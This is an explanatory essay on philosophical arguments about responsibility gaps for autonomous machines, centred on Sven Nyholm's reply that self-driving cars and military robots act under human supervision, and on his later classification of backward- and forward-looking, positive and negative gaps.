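# Sven Nyholm on Responsibility Gaps and Autonomous AI

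## The argument that no one is responsible for what autonomous machines do

Sven Nyholm is professor of the ethics of artificial intelligence at LMU Munich. He disputes the claim, made by several other philosophers, that when a robot, self-driving car or autonomous weapon injures or kills someone, there may be nobody it would be fair to blame. In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2017), he argued that there is much less reason for this worry than many ethicists think, because the machines act under human supervision.

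Philosophers say there is a responsibility gap when it seems right to hold someone responsible for an outcome, but no one can justifiably be held responsible. The best-known arguments that autonomous machines create such gaps appeared between 2004 and 2016, and Nyholm set out to answer them.

### Control and foresight

Moral responsibility, the kind that opens a person to praise or blame, usually has two conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) calls them the control condition and the epistemic condition. The person must have had enough control over what she did, and some awareness of what she was doing and what might come of it. In the entry's example, John presses a button on a wall, which starts a treadmill while Mary is standing on it, and she falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch,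 it seems wrong to blame him. But if he never read a conspicuous warning above the button, his ignorance may be his own fault, and most philosophers think that sort of ignorance is not an excuse. This is one reason writers often define the second condition by what a person could reasonably have foreseen.

A person can cause a harm without being to blame for it. A handbook chapter, *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), describes a scientist who gets a fly in her eye, stumbles and breaks a tube of poison, killing her colleagues. She caused their deaths, but she would be morally responsible for them only if, say, she had dropped the tube on purpose. Legal responsibility can differ from both causal and moral responsibility. Under strict liability, a court can make a company pay for a harm without finding that it did anything wrong.

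Not every harm without a known culprit is a responsibility gap. Someone who treads in chewing gum cannot find the person who dropped it, but that person exists and is to blame. When a storm wrecks a house despite every reasonable precaution, nobody is to blame, and nobody seriously thinks someone should be. The survey article *Responsibility Gaps* favours a test from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. Under this test, a gap exists only if something with at least minimal agency did the deed, no one is responsible for it, and a human who did the same thing would be responsible. A storm fails the first condition, but it is less clear whether a robot does.

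### A machine that changes its own rules

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias begins with ordinary machines. The operator is responsible for what a machine does as long as it works as the manufacturer specified, because she knows from the manual what to expect and is therefore in control. If the machine departs from the specification, responsibility returns to the manufacturer. For example, a man is responsible if he burns down his house with a candle, but people blame the manufacturer if the candle explodes.

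A learning machine upsets this arrangement because it changes the rules it acts on while it is in use. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that stores a picture of each stretch of ground it crosses, with an estimate of how hard the crossing was, and uses these records to steer when it meets similar ground. The rover drives into a hole. The operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can answer that the learning method was appropriate, that he implemented it correctly, and that the rover acted on experience it gathered after landing. In another case, an adaptive lift leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a business meeting at considerable cost. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lift will eventually reach the lowest possible waiting times overall, but it could not have predicted or prevented this particular wait.

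The strongest argument in Matthias's paper is that longer testing would not have solved the problem with the lift. A system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. If it must also keep adapting, for instance to a week-long conference that changes the traffic in the building, it has to go on learning, and so making errors, after installation. The designer cannot remove the errors without removing the learning. In a conventional program every fault is the programmer's, and he can find it by reading the code. A neural network's knowledge lies in a large matrix of numerical weights, so he can only probe it from outside, and if the weights keep changing, the results go out of date. Matthias adds that human supervision is sometimes impossible, and that society will not give these machines up, since tasks like traffic control and medical diagnosis are too complicated for fixed programs.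 Makers and operators therefore lack both foresight and control, and blaming them would be unjust.

The strength of this argument depends on how precisely a person must foresee a harm to be responsible for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers require a belief that an event of exactly that kind might follow, while others require only a belief that someone might get hurt. The stricter requirement gives the designer of a learning machine a good excuse. Under the looser one, a company that sells a machine knowing that it must make mistakes may have foreseen enough to be responsible, at least where the mistakes can injure people. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, where he allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings, though he treats this as a separate question.

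The appeal to control has a similar weakness. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* describes a driver who knows he has epilepsy, has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. He has no control over the car during the seizure, but few people would excuse him, because he knew the risk and chose to drive.

### A war crime without a culprit

Robert Sparrow's argument about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007) is less vulnerable to this sort of reply because it does not rest on unpredictability alone. Sparrow imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned, and the orders were clear. The machine had reasons for what it did, perhaps that guarding prisoners would require too many resources. A human pilot who did the same would face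 a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should face it here.

He thinks the question is decisive because, on his view of just war, an army may fight only if someone can bear responsibility for the people it kills. An army that kills without meeting that condition treats the enemy "like vermin", and the relatives of the dead have a claim to know who was responsible and why. Accidents happen in any war, but no army may use a weapon whose nature typically leaves nobody responsible for its victims.

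Sparrow then considers who could be held responsible, starting with the programmers. They are to blame if they were negligent, but they might not have been. They may have told the army that the system sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case the army accepted that risk by deploying it. More importantly, a machine that learns from its surroundings can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming them for these choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

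That seems to leave the commanding officer who sent the weapon into action. Armed forces prefer this answer, and Sparrow sees its appeal for existing weapons. An officer who orders artillery fire accepts that some shells will land off target, and he is responsible for the people they kill. But a shell does not pick its target. If an autonomous weapon really does, the officer's orders influence what happens without determining it, and he would be punished for a decision he did not make. Sparrow distinguishes this autonomy from unreliability. A child assassin might be more likely to kill a particular enemy than a bomb dropped from a great height, but the child could still do something else.

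Holding the machine itself responsible means regarding it as a fit target of punishment, and on Sparrow's view nothing counts as punishment unless it causes suffering. An army could dock a robot's wages, lock it up or destroy it, but this would be punishment only if the robot suffered in a way that moved people to sympathy, so that they would feel they had seriously wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. Sparrow does not believe that machines will ever be able to suffer in this way. If they could, sending them to war would no longer spare soldiers, because the machines would be soldiers whose deaths mattered as much as human deaths.

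Sparrow argues that a machine could have enough autonomy to excuse its commander but too little to be responsible itself, and he compares such machines to child soldiers. Child soldiers make decisions that their commanders do not control, but they do not understand the morality of their actions well enough to deserve punishment. He expects intelligent weapons to remain in a similar position for the foreseeable future. He grants that requiring a human to approve every attack would avoid the problem for a while, but he expects combat to become too fast for this. An army that used such weapons would then either hold no one responsible for the deaths or risk punishing its officers unfairly.

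Sparrow's argument depends on the sense in which the machine "could" choose otherwise, which he admits must remain somewhat mysterious. He takes no position on how far any existing or future weapon is truly autonomous, so his conclusion is conditional. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* uses his comparison with child soldiers to support the opposite conclusion, since most people would hold the recruiting officer responsible if a child with a gun killed civilians.

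### Who pays, and whom to punish

Similar reasoning reached the roads with Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014), in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*. They assume that self-driving cars will crash less often than the average driver. Their reason for limiting the manufacturers' liability is practical: too heavy a burden might stop companies from developing cars that would save lives. (They would not spare a company that knowingly sold a car with a major safety defect, as Ford did with the Pinto.)

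It is harder to decide what the user is responsible for. The law could require her to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin accept such a duty for as long as people can carry it out, but they doubt that this will be very long. Between 2005 and 2009, cars in Germany had about one accident with injuries for every 1.46 million kilometres. Self-driving cars should do better, and hardly anyone could sit idle and stay alert for something so rare. Blaming a user who never had a real chance to prevent the crash would be a form of defamation. Another possibility is to hold each user responsible for whatever her own car does because she took the risk of using it, but a user whose car crashes took the same risk as every other user and was merely unlucky.

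Their solution is for all users to share the cost of crashes, through a tax or mandatory insurance that might depend partly on miles driven. The users have done nothing blameworthy, but they take part in a practice that endangers others, so they should carry its costs.

This would compensate the victims, but Nyholm observes that many people would probably not be satisfied with it. He connects their dissatisfaction with John Danaher's argument in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016). For Danaher, a retribution gap exists when people want to see someone punished for a harm but no one is an appropriate target.

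Danaher argues that people who suffer harm look for a culprit. The experimental work he cites suggests that they punish according to what they think the wrongdoer deserves, even when they say they care more about deterrence. Robots are unlikely to be perfect, so even if they are safer than people, they will cause more harm as they take over more activities, and people will look for someone to blame. But retributive blame requires that a person intended the harm, or was reckless or grossly negligent about it. Ordinary negligence is not enough. Danaher doubts that robots have the mental states this requires. Their makers do, but if a robot learns to behave in ways that nobody expected, the makers neither intended the harm nor recklessly ignored it. Some blame may still fall on them, but it will be weak, spread over a large team, and far too little to match the gravity of a death. Danaher also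 rejects the idea that building such a machine is reckless in itself, because people do not judge the makers of other useful devices that way and because retribution is supposed to give people exactly what they deserve.

Compensation does not close this gap. To win a negligence claim, a victim typically has to show that the defendant could reasonably have foreseen the injury, which is hard when a learning machine caused it. Strict liability and social insurance funds remove that requirement, so they are good at getting money to victims. But retribution depends on a finding of fault, which these schemes do not require and a larger payment would not supply. Danaher points to the aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis, when the public wanted individual bankers punished, not just their companies. Punishing a faultless manufacturer more harshly would only produce a scapegoat, and he has doubts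 about treating company managers like military commanders who answer for their troops. He fears that if the desire for punishment goes unmet, people may lose trust in the law and turn to vigilantism.

A strict retributivist could reply that there is no gap here, since nobody who deserves punishment is escaping it. Danaher concedes this. He describes a mismatch between what people want and what justice allows, which is a weaker claim than Sparrow's, that someone must be able to answer for the deaths. People may also simply blame the robot. In one study Danaher cites, people ascribed more responsibility to a delivery robot the more autonomy it had. He replies that blaming the robot would satisfy the desire for punishment only by a mistake, and that companies could exploit this mistake by designing robots that draw blame away from the company.

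All these arguments depend on the premise that the machine acts independently of any human being, and Danaher is the most explicit about it. He says that a remotely piloted drone creates no responsibility gap because the person at the controls is to blame. For Matthias, the machine's independence comes from learning, and for Sparrow, it comes from having ends of its own. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's argument about users, who are little more than passengers, also depends on this independence.

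Nyholm points out that a machine's unpredictability is not enough to put human responsibility in doubt. Someone who chooses to use a dangerous device that runs on a randomising algorithm, knowing that he can neither predict nor control it, is responsible for the harm it does. Human responsibility is in doubt only if the machine is an agent in some substantial sense and acts on its own. Nyholm grants that self-driving cars and military robots are fairly sophisticated agents, but he denies that they act on their own.

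## Nyholm's reply: the machines act under human supervision

Nyholm begins with two crashes from 2016. On Valentine's Day, one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus in Mountain View, California, without injuring anyone. The blame for earlier collisions had always gone to human drivers, but this time Google admitted in its accident report that "we clearly bear some responsibility". In May, a Tesla Model S in autopilot mode hit a truck that its sensors had not detected, killing the man in the Tesla. It was the first death in a crash of this kind. Tesla expressed sympathy for his family but stressed that the customer is "always in control and responsible".

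Google promised to update its software to predict better what buses and other large vehicles will do, and Tesla promised to make its sensors better at spotting moving objects in strong sunlight. Nyholm takes Tesla's promise as a sort of admission that the car had helped to cause the death, although the company denied that it was legally, and perhaps also morally, responsible. The two companies gave different answers about who was responsible, but neither said that nobody was. Both could also change how their cars would behave in future, which is important in Nyholm's argument.

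### The argument in outline

Nyholm thinks the debate has concentrated too much on accidents and malfunctions, so he starts from machines that are working as intended. He does not number the steps of his argument, but it comes to this:

1. A machine puts human responsibility in doubt only if it is an agent that acts on its own. Unpredictability is not enough.
2. Self-driving cars and military robots pursue goals that people set for them, and people watch over them and can stop or update them.
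3. An agent in that position is collaborating with the people in charge of it. It is not acting on its own.
4. If some partners in a collaboration can be held responsible and others cannot, those who can, and who start, supervise and manage it, are responsible for what it does.
5. The humans can be held responsible, and the machines cannot.
6. So humans are responsible for what these machines do, and the difficult question is which humans.

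The first step relies on the example of the randomising device, which works because the user knows the device is dangerous. The example does not settle how to judge a maker who tested a learning machine carefully and had good reason to believe it was safe.

### Which kinds of agency a car has

Some philosophers decide whether something is an agent by asking whether its actions are intentional, or what reasons it acts on. Nyholm doesn't object to this in general, but for robots he thinks it is better to ask first what functions a system can perform. This lets him call a car an agent without first deciding whether it has a mind.

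Nyholm distinguishes several grades of agency, all of which can be limited to a single domain, such as traffic. Basic agency means pursuing a goal using a representation of the surroundings. His example, from the philosopher Philip Pettit, is a robot that moves around a room looking for objects of a certain shape and puts any it finds into a bucket. Principled agency adds rules about how to pursue the goal, as when a footballer tries to score within the rules of the game. In supervised agency (in full, "supervised and deferential principled agency"), an authority also watches the agent and can stop it or take control, as a referee steps in when a player breaks the rules.

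The most demanding grade is responsible agency. A responsible agent can understand criticism of its conduct and respond by changing what it is doing or by defending it with an appeal to principles. This involves more than answering to a boss, because the agent may stand its ground. People who argue in this way treat each other as equals who owe each other reasons. A being that can argue in this way, and that others can therefore hold responsible, is a moral agent.

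A self-driving car has every grade except the last. It uses its sensors and an internal model of the road to reach a destination, and its programmers make it follow the traffic rules. The person inside or the engineers who monitor and update it also supervise it. But the car cannot discuss the reasons for and against its driving, or take responsibility for it. Nyholm wrote this in 2017, before chatbots could argue about their own conduct. A carmaker could now fit a car with a language model that gives reasons for each manoeuvre, so his claim depends on whether producing such reasons amounts to understanding criticism and taking responsibility.

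### From supervision to collaboration

A small child resembles the car in several ways. She can cross a room to fetch her toys, follow her parents' rules and stop when they tell her to, but she cannot yet debate the merits of what she does. (She is also much more versatile than the car, which can act only in traffic.)

Supervision alone does not show that an agent is collaborating with anyone. A child who plays with her toys because she feels like it is acting on her own, even if her parents are watching. Suppose instead that a parent tells her to rake leaves and watches to make sure she does it properly. Nyholm thinks the parent and child do this together, even if the child does most of the work, because the raking was the parent's idea and serves the parent's goal. He calls this collaborative agency, as opposed to individual agency.

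On this test, the car is like the child with the rake. It drives to the grocery store because someone needs groceries, and its designers and lawmakers decide how safely it must drive and which rules it must follow. Nyholm concludes that a self-driving car, unlike a small child, is not capable of individual agency at all. Military robots likewise serve goals that commanding officers set. Officers dissatisfied with a robot can stop using it or ask the engineers to alter it. Nyholm cites the US Defense Science Board, which told commanders in a 2012 report on military autonomy that "all machines are supervised by humans to some degree".

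This step is hard to assess because people set a machine's goals only at a fairly general level; nobody tells the car when to change lanes, for example. Nyholm answers that the car does not choose its *primary* goals, and he treats what it does along the way as a means to them. That seems natural for a lane change, but less so for a weapon that selects the people it will kill.

### The bank robbery and the cases modelled on it

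Serving another person's goal does not by itself excuse anyone. A hired gardener who carelessly injures a passer-by is still to blame, even though the garden belongs to someone else. Nyholm's next example therefore pairs an adult with a partner who is not a moral agent. An adult and a child rob a bank on the adult's initiative. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, while the adult supervises and would start giving orders if necessary. Nyholm thinks the adult is clearly the one to hold responsible.

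He then describes two car cases. In one, modelled on the Tesla crash, the person in the car supervises the driving and would take over or give new instructions if needed. That person is responsible, as Tesla maintained. In the other, modelled on the Google crash, the car's makers monitor its performance and regularly update it so that it drives the way they think it should. Here the makers are mainly responsible.

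The military cases are similar. If commanding officers set a robot's goals and will stop using it when it fails to achieve them, they are responsible for what it does. If the designers also track whether the officers are satisfied, and modify the robot accordingly, it makes sense to ask whether the officers or the designers are more responsible. Nyholm contrasts these robots with one that magically appears on a battlefield and joins the fighting. Nobody built it or sent it there, so there might be a real responsibility gap.

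The case modelled on Tesla is the weakest of these, because Nyholm stipulates that the driver is supervising. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin had argued that hardly anyone could stay alert for an emergency that almost never comes. If they are right, many drivers will not fit Nyholm's description and will not always be in control. Nyholm reports their argument but does not rebut it. He can still avoid a gap by holding the company responsible, as in the Google case. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin had a practical reason for limiting manufacturers' liability, which does not show that manufacturers are not responsible.

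### Five questions for finding who is responsible

Nyholm calls the person or group with whom responsibility for a machine's conduct lies the responsibility-locus. It can be difficult to find when someone buys a car that the manufacturer continues to monitor and update. The owner decides where to go and the company determines how the car gets there, so the car is collaborating with both of them. Nyholm does not try to settle who is more responsible. He suggests asking:

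1. Who is supervising and controlling the car while it drives itself?
2. Who is able to start it, take over or at least stop it?
3. Whose preferences about driving style does it follow?
4. Who is better placed to observe how it actually behaves on the road?
5. Who understands how it works, at least in broad outline?

Nyholm would ask the same questions about a military robot. The questions about supervising and stopping the machine correspond to the control condition for responsibility, and those about observing and understanding it correspond roughly to the epistemic condition. He adds that not all responsibility comes from direct control, since it also depends on who owns the car and what role each person has.

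Nyholm does not say how much weight each question should have, so the questions are most useful when their answers agree. The answers differ for a car like the Tesla, because the driver is supposed to supervise it and can take over, but the company decides how it drives and understands it far better.

A driverless taxi is a clearer case. Nyholm's paper does not discuss one, so the answers that follow apply his questions but are not his own. Waymo runs a taxi service in several American cities with nobody at the wheel. Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's cars from freeways starting 11 November 2026. Three of them had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and in another incident a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers during a traffic break on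 Highway 280. Waymo said the incidents near the construction site involved no injuries or collisions.

The order applied only to California, but Waymo also suspended freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, the other places where it offered them, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Potter noted in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second time that year safety problems had led the company to halt freeway rides in California.

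For the cars that drove into the construction closure, almost every answer points to Waymo rather than the passenger. The passenger chose the destination, but Waymo supervised the car, determined how it would drive and understood how it worked. She might have been able to end her own ride, but Waymo could take all its cars off the freeway, and it did. She may have had a good view of the road ahead, but the department complained of "recurring incursions", and a passenger on a single journey cannot know that other cars have made the same mistake. Waymo also operates the service, while she is only a customer.

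The regulator can also stop the cars, which complicates this a little. It might well share the blame if it let a dangerous car back on the road too early. But it does not run the service or decide how the cars drive, so this looks like one of the cases where, as Nyholm says, roles matter as well as control.

If Waymo found a dangerous fault in its cars and could not yet repair it, that would not create a responsibility gap either. Nyholm's view requires that people can update a machine or at least stop it, and the company could still keep the affected cars off the road. If it let them drive anyway, it would be much like the user of the randomising device, because it would know about the danger. But Waymo has many employees, and Nyholm's questions do not determine which of them should answer for a crash. Critics later raised this objection.

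### How far the reply reaches

Nyholm claims that there is "much less room" for justified worries about responsibility gaps, but he accepts that genuine gaps could appear if people lost control of an advanced robot and could not stop it. He thinks such cases need their own framework, and that fears about them should not determine how people assign responsibility for machines they can control, even if only indirectly.

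He also writes that it is "imperative" to build cars and weapons that people can control and update, or at least stop. His conclusion therefore depends partly on designers doing what he thinks they should. His argument would not cover a weapon that an army deployed but could not recall. He allows that other machines might be different, since someone who wants to create a robot friend or lover may have good reason to make it more independent.

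Nyholm replies to Sparrow by name. Sparrow excused the commanding officer because the officer's orders do not determine which target the weapon selects. The bank robbery example suggests that this standard is too demanding, since the adult is responsible even though she does not determine everything the armed child does. The example is awkward for Sparrow because he himself draws a comparison with child soldiers.

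Sparrow could reply that the adult in the bank can intervene in time, whereas he expects combat to become too fast for an officer to do so. An officer might learn only after the soldiers were dead that his aircraft had bombed them as they surrendered. In Nyholm's military cases, the officers need only be ready to stop using a robot that performs badly. The power to withdraw the aircraft afterwards is probably not enough to make an officer responsible for its first war crime. A better reason to hold him responsible is that he sent it into battle knowing what it might do. The randomising device supports that reason, but then his responsibility depends on his decision to take the risk and very little on supervision.

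The reply bears less directly on Danaher's argument. Nyholm says his view also leaves less room for retribution gaps, but the main text gives no separate argument for this. Presumably he thinks that if the supervisors are responsible, there is someone to blame. But a supervisor can be responsible without the intention, recklessness or gross negligence that Danaher thinks punishment requires. Google accepted some responsibility for hitting the bus, but few people would conclude that its engineers deserved to be punished. If the crash had killed a passenger on the bus, the family might still have wanted someone to be punished, even though nobody deserved it.

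The paper's references do not include Matthias, whose argument from foresight is the one that supervision does least to answer. A building manager can switch off an adaptive lift, but only after it has started to go wrong, and by then the executive may have missed his meeting. Nyholm took up Matthias's work later. His 2023 textbook, *This is Technology Ethics*, has a chapter on responsibility gaps, and he and Danaher made a podcast that discusses the book's chapters in detail, according to Schmidt's *Book review* (2024). The reading list for the episode *Technology and Responsibility Gaps* includes both Matthias's paper and Sparrow's.

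In *Humans and Robots* (2020), Nyholm compares robots with children under their parents' supervision, as in his original reply, and asks who supervises a machine, switches it on, monitors it and understands it. Sand (2020), in the review *Sven Nyholm: Humans and Robots*, found this a convincing alternative to treating robot agency as all or nothing. Sand was less sure about Nyholm's advice to look for acceptable ways of interpreting robots as agents of some sort, and asked what would follow if the only acceptable interpretation of a robot's behaviour were that it is not an agent. Morales (2023), in *A Review of Humans and Robots*, objected that the book leaves it unclear how robot agency is related to agency in general. Neither criticism much weakens the claim that humans are responsible, since on Nyholm's view only a machine that is an agent could put their responsibility in doubt.

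The chapter on responsibility in *This is Technology Ethics* still has a section on teams of humans and machines, but it also has sections on whether people could fill responsibility gaps by voluntarily taking responsibility and whether some gaps might be welcome. Flattery, in the review *Sven Nyholm, This Is Technology Ethics*, describes the responsibility gaps discussed in that chapter as occurring when people have not managed to control their technologies. In 2017 Nyholm mentioned such cases but set them aside.

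## Nyholm's later view: several kinds of gap, and who is willing to fill them

In 2017 Nyholm was mainly concerned with who is to blame when a machine does harm. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argued that the responsibility gap is at least four problems, and that learning machines are only one of the causes. Nyholm later fitted their four gaps into his own classification.

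### Culpability, accountability and active responsibility

A culpability gap opens when someone suffers a wrong and everyone involved has a good excuse. A driver might use one company's automated system, which runs another company's software and learns from data about other people's driving, while public agencies set the technical standards and license the drivers. This can lead to an avoidable crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented. Matthias traced the gap to machines that learn, but bureaucracies and companies can create one without them. This is the problem of many hands, the difficulty of saying who is responsible when many people each contribute a little to an outcome. AI adds more contributors and makes the outcome harder to foresee. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who can expect to be excused will take less care.

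Moral accountability is the duty to explain one's reasons to others. A doctor who relies on a diagnostic program may be unable to explain her diagnosis to a patient, because neither she nor the program's designers can follow how it distinguishes positive cases from negative ones. Commercial secrecy can make this worse. This accountability gap can arise even when nobody has done anything wrong.

Public accountability is a similar duty that officials owe to citizens. Caseworkers who dealt with people directly once had considerable discretion. When an agency automates its decisions, much of that discretion passes to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private companies and whom the public rarely sees. Some US states have used digital systems to allocate welfare benefits, and when these systems made mistakes, the contractors were sometimes unable or unwilling to explain why.

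Active responsibility concerns what people ought to do before anything goes wrong. People may fail to recognise such an obligation, as when a manager at a technology company sincerely believes that protecting users' privacy is not her job. They may also recognise it but fail to meet it, as when soldiers know that they must use a new weapon lawfully but lack the training to do so or the strength to resist pressure from their superiors.

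### Meaningful human control

The remedy Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose is meaningful human control, an idea that came out of the debate about autonomous weapons. Engineers usually say that a person controls a machine if her actions reliably cause its behaviour. On the version that Santoni de Sio developed with the philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven, what matters is how the machine's behaviour relates to people's reasons and abilities. It has two conditions:

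- **Tracking:** the whole system, including the people and organisations around the machine, must respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts.
- **Tracing:** for each relevant action, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must know what it can and cannot do, and must also understand that she may have to answer for it and be able to do so.

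A self-driving car in its own lane, with signs it can read and fairly predictable traffic, might satisfy the tracking condition even without supervision. A weapon on a battlefield probably would not, because it would fail to respond to things that matter morally, such as the wish of the enemy soldiers in Sparrow's example to surrender. The car could still fail the tracing condition if its managers understand its limits but do not care enough about preventing accidents, while its drivers care but lack the skill to intervene. No single person would then have everything the condition requires, even though the managers and drivers together would.

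This makes supervision less important than it was for Nyholm in 2017, although he sees a close resemblance to his own list of questions. Tracking is similar to asking whose preferences the machine follows, and tracing to asking who understands how it works. His list now has a sixth question, about who can update the machine or request an update. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree with him that ignorance of what a machine will do is not always an excuse. A commander who knowingly deploys an unpredictable weapon can be culpable for the civilians it kills.

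The two conditions are more useful for designing a system than for deciding what to do after a failure. If nobody had the knowledge and motivation that tracing requires, the system was not under meaningful human control. To blame a particular person, one would also have to show that this person should have made sure the condition was met.

### Nyholm's four kinds of gap

Nyholm (2024) gave his own classification of responsibility gaps in the chapter *Responsibility Gaps, Value Alignment, and Meaningful Human Control over Artificial Intelligence*. It combines two distinctions. The first is between backward-looking responsibility for what has already happened and forward-looking responsibility for making sure that something does or does not happen. The second is between negative responsibility for bad outcomes and positive responsibility for good ones.

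| Kind of gap | Who seems to be missing | Example | Gaps already described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward-looking, negative | Someone to blame for a bad outcome | A self-driving car kills a pedestrian | Matthias's and Sparrow's gaps; Danaher's retribution gap; gaps in culpability, moral accountability and public accountability |
| Backward-looking, positive | Someone who deserves credit for a good outcome | AlphaGo defeats a Go champion | The achievement gap |
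| Forward-looking, negative | Someone responsible for preventing a bad outcome | A car is travelling fast near pedestrians | Nyholm's own "obligation gap"; the gap in active responsibility |
| Forward-looking, positive | Someone responsible for bringing about a good outcome | Future AI systems could fit human values | None that Nyholm knew of |

Three of the four gaps from 2021 therefore belong to just one of Nyholm's kinds. He also defines his gaps rather loosely. Most of his definitions require only that it be unclear who is responsible, whereas Sparrow's argument requires that nobody is, so some of Nyholm's gaps might disappear after a proper investigation.

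His example of missing credit is AlphaGo's victory in March 2016 over Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion at Go. AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, won four of the five games. It had been trained on thousands of games and millions more that it played against itself. Its developers did not understand its strategies, and none of them could have beaten Lee. A DeepMind employee placed AlphaGo's stones on the board, but according to Big Think, Nyholm points out in his recent book that nobody regarded this man as the new champion.

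DeepMind can take credit for building AlphaGo, but Nyholm argues that building a program that finds winning moves is a different action from recommending those moves, which DeepMind did not do. This could conflict with his 2017 view that the makers were mainly responsible in the case modelled on Google's crash, since building a self-driving car is also a different action from driving it into a bus. He needs a reason why credit should require a closer connection to the outcome than blame does, and his later work offers one.

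The forward-looking negative gap depends on the common view that someone has a duty only if it would be appropriate to blame her for failing to fulfil it without an excuse. Nobody can appropriately blame a car, so it has no duty to avoid pedestrians. Nyholm suggests that if no one would be to blame for a collision, there may also be no one with a duty to prevent it. This is less convincing, because the manufacturer has duties even if the car has none. For example, it ought to test its cars' brakes even if it could not have foreseen a particular collision.

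### Who is responsible for making AI good?

Nyholm thinks earlier writers on responsibility gaps overlooked the forward-looking positive kind. His example is value alignment, which means making AI systems fit human values, goals or interests. An aligned system might reliably diagnose cancer and suggest effective treatments. It would be very good if someone built it, but Nyholm doubts that anyone in particular has a responsibility to.

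He argues that both ordinary morality and the main moral theories treat duties to benefit people as much weaker than duties not to harm them. Kant thought that everyone should make other people's happiness one of their aims but need not pursue it all the time. Utilitarians seem to demand more, since they hold that the right action is the one that does the most good. But Bentham and Mill thought that people would usually promote the general good best by pursuing their own interests, so long as they did not harm others. If aligning future AI is a way of doing good, then perhaps no one is obliged to do it, even if everyone would welcome it.

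An obvious objection is that developers have a strict duty not to build harmful AI, and that alignment is part of this duty. Nyholm replies that this would treat doing good only as a means of avoiding harm, when it should also be an end in itself. That is a reasonable answer for the cancer program, since a company that decides not to develop it has not injured anyone. It works less well for a powerful system whose goals conflict with human interests, because building one puts other people in danger, and ordinary morality is strict about that. Nyholm's gap therefore concerns the benefits AI might bring more than the harm it might do.

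The gap was also not entirely new. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci define active responsibility as a duty to promote shared goals and values, and they say engineers should ideally contribute to people's well-being. Nyholm leaves this out when he puts their gap wholly on the negative side. The two views still differ, because Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think engineers have the duty but may not recognise it or act on it, whereas Nyholm questions whether anyone has a strong duty of this kind.

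If he is right, meaningful human control and his own solution from 2017 both face a problem. Both depend partly on machines doing what people want or have reason to want, which is a form of alignment. If nobody is responsible for achieving alignment, nobody is responsible for something both solutions need in order to fill the other gaps. But here too, the duty not to harm people may be enough to make someone responsible. For example, a carmaker can be responsible for making its cars stop for pedestrians without having a general duty to improve the world.

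### Willing volunteers

One way to fill a gap is for someone to step forward and take responsibility. Nyholm expects people's willingness to do this to vary in two ways:

- People are keener to claim credit for a good outcome than to accept blame for a bad one. Credit brings praise and rewards, while blame can bring guilt, criticism, fines or worse.
- People are keener to claim credit for something good that has already happened than to promise to bring something good about. Claiming credit afterwards costs little, but a promise may take up time and money that they would rather spend on something else.

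Nyholm acknowledges exceptions. Parents gladly take responsibility for their children's future, though he does not expect companies to feel the same way about strangers who might benefit from their products. He bases these predictions on what people stand to gain or lose, and he calls them hypothesized. Some people also turn down credit they could easily have kept. In 2023 the artist Boris Eldagsen won a Sony photography prize for an image he had made with generative AI. According to Big Think, he declined the award and said that using such a tool does not earn anyone credit as a photographer.

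Volunteers solve the practical problem of finding someone who will accept responsibility, but they may not be the right people to hold responsible. If a DeepMind engineer claimed AlphaGo's victory as her own, journalists would have someone to congratulate, but she would not have chosen the moves or understood why they worked. Nyholm thinks people are most likely to volunteer when there is credit to claim, and that these volunteers often do not deserve it.

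### Credit is harder to deserve than blame

Nyholm also finds a difference between credit and blame in what people deserve, as distinct from what they are willing to accept. He and Danaher co-wrote *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (2023), a short article on text written by language models, with Porsdam Mann, Earp and others. They argue that a person can be to blame for a bad outcome she never intended if she was reckless or negligent, but that to deserve credit for a good one, she must have put in some effort, shown some talent or made some sacrifice. Someone who publishes a chatbot's false claims without checking them can therefore be to blame for the damage, while a student who hands in a chatbot's excellent essay deserves little or no credit for it.

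This gives the reason missing from Nyholm's discussion of AlphaGo. A company can be to blame for a crash because it designed or tested the car carelessly, even though it did not do the driving. DeepMind used great skill to build AlphaGo, but the skill that won the games was not its own. The defence is limited, because negligence cannot explain why a company should be to blame if it was careful and its car still killed someone. This is the kind of case that worried Matthias.

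In a talk from February 2024, *AI, Positive and Negative Responsibility Gaps, and Two Asymmetries*, Nyholm added that positive and negative gaps also differ in how hard they are to fill. In the abstract of another talk, *AI and the Risk of Undermining Human Responsibility*, he says that gaps in praise are harder to fill than gaps in blame. This is compatible with his chapter, where he expected volunteers mainly when there was credit to claim, because many people can want credit that few, if any, have earned. Nyholm (2025), in *The Future of Human Responsibility*, argues that philosophers need to consider both people's incentives and the standards for deserving praise and blame.

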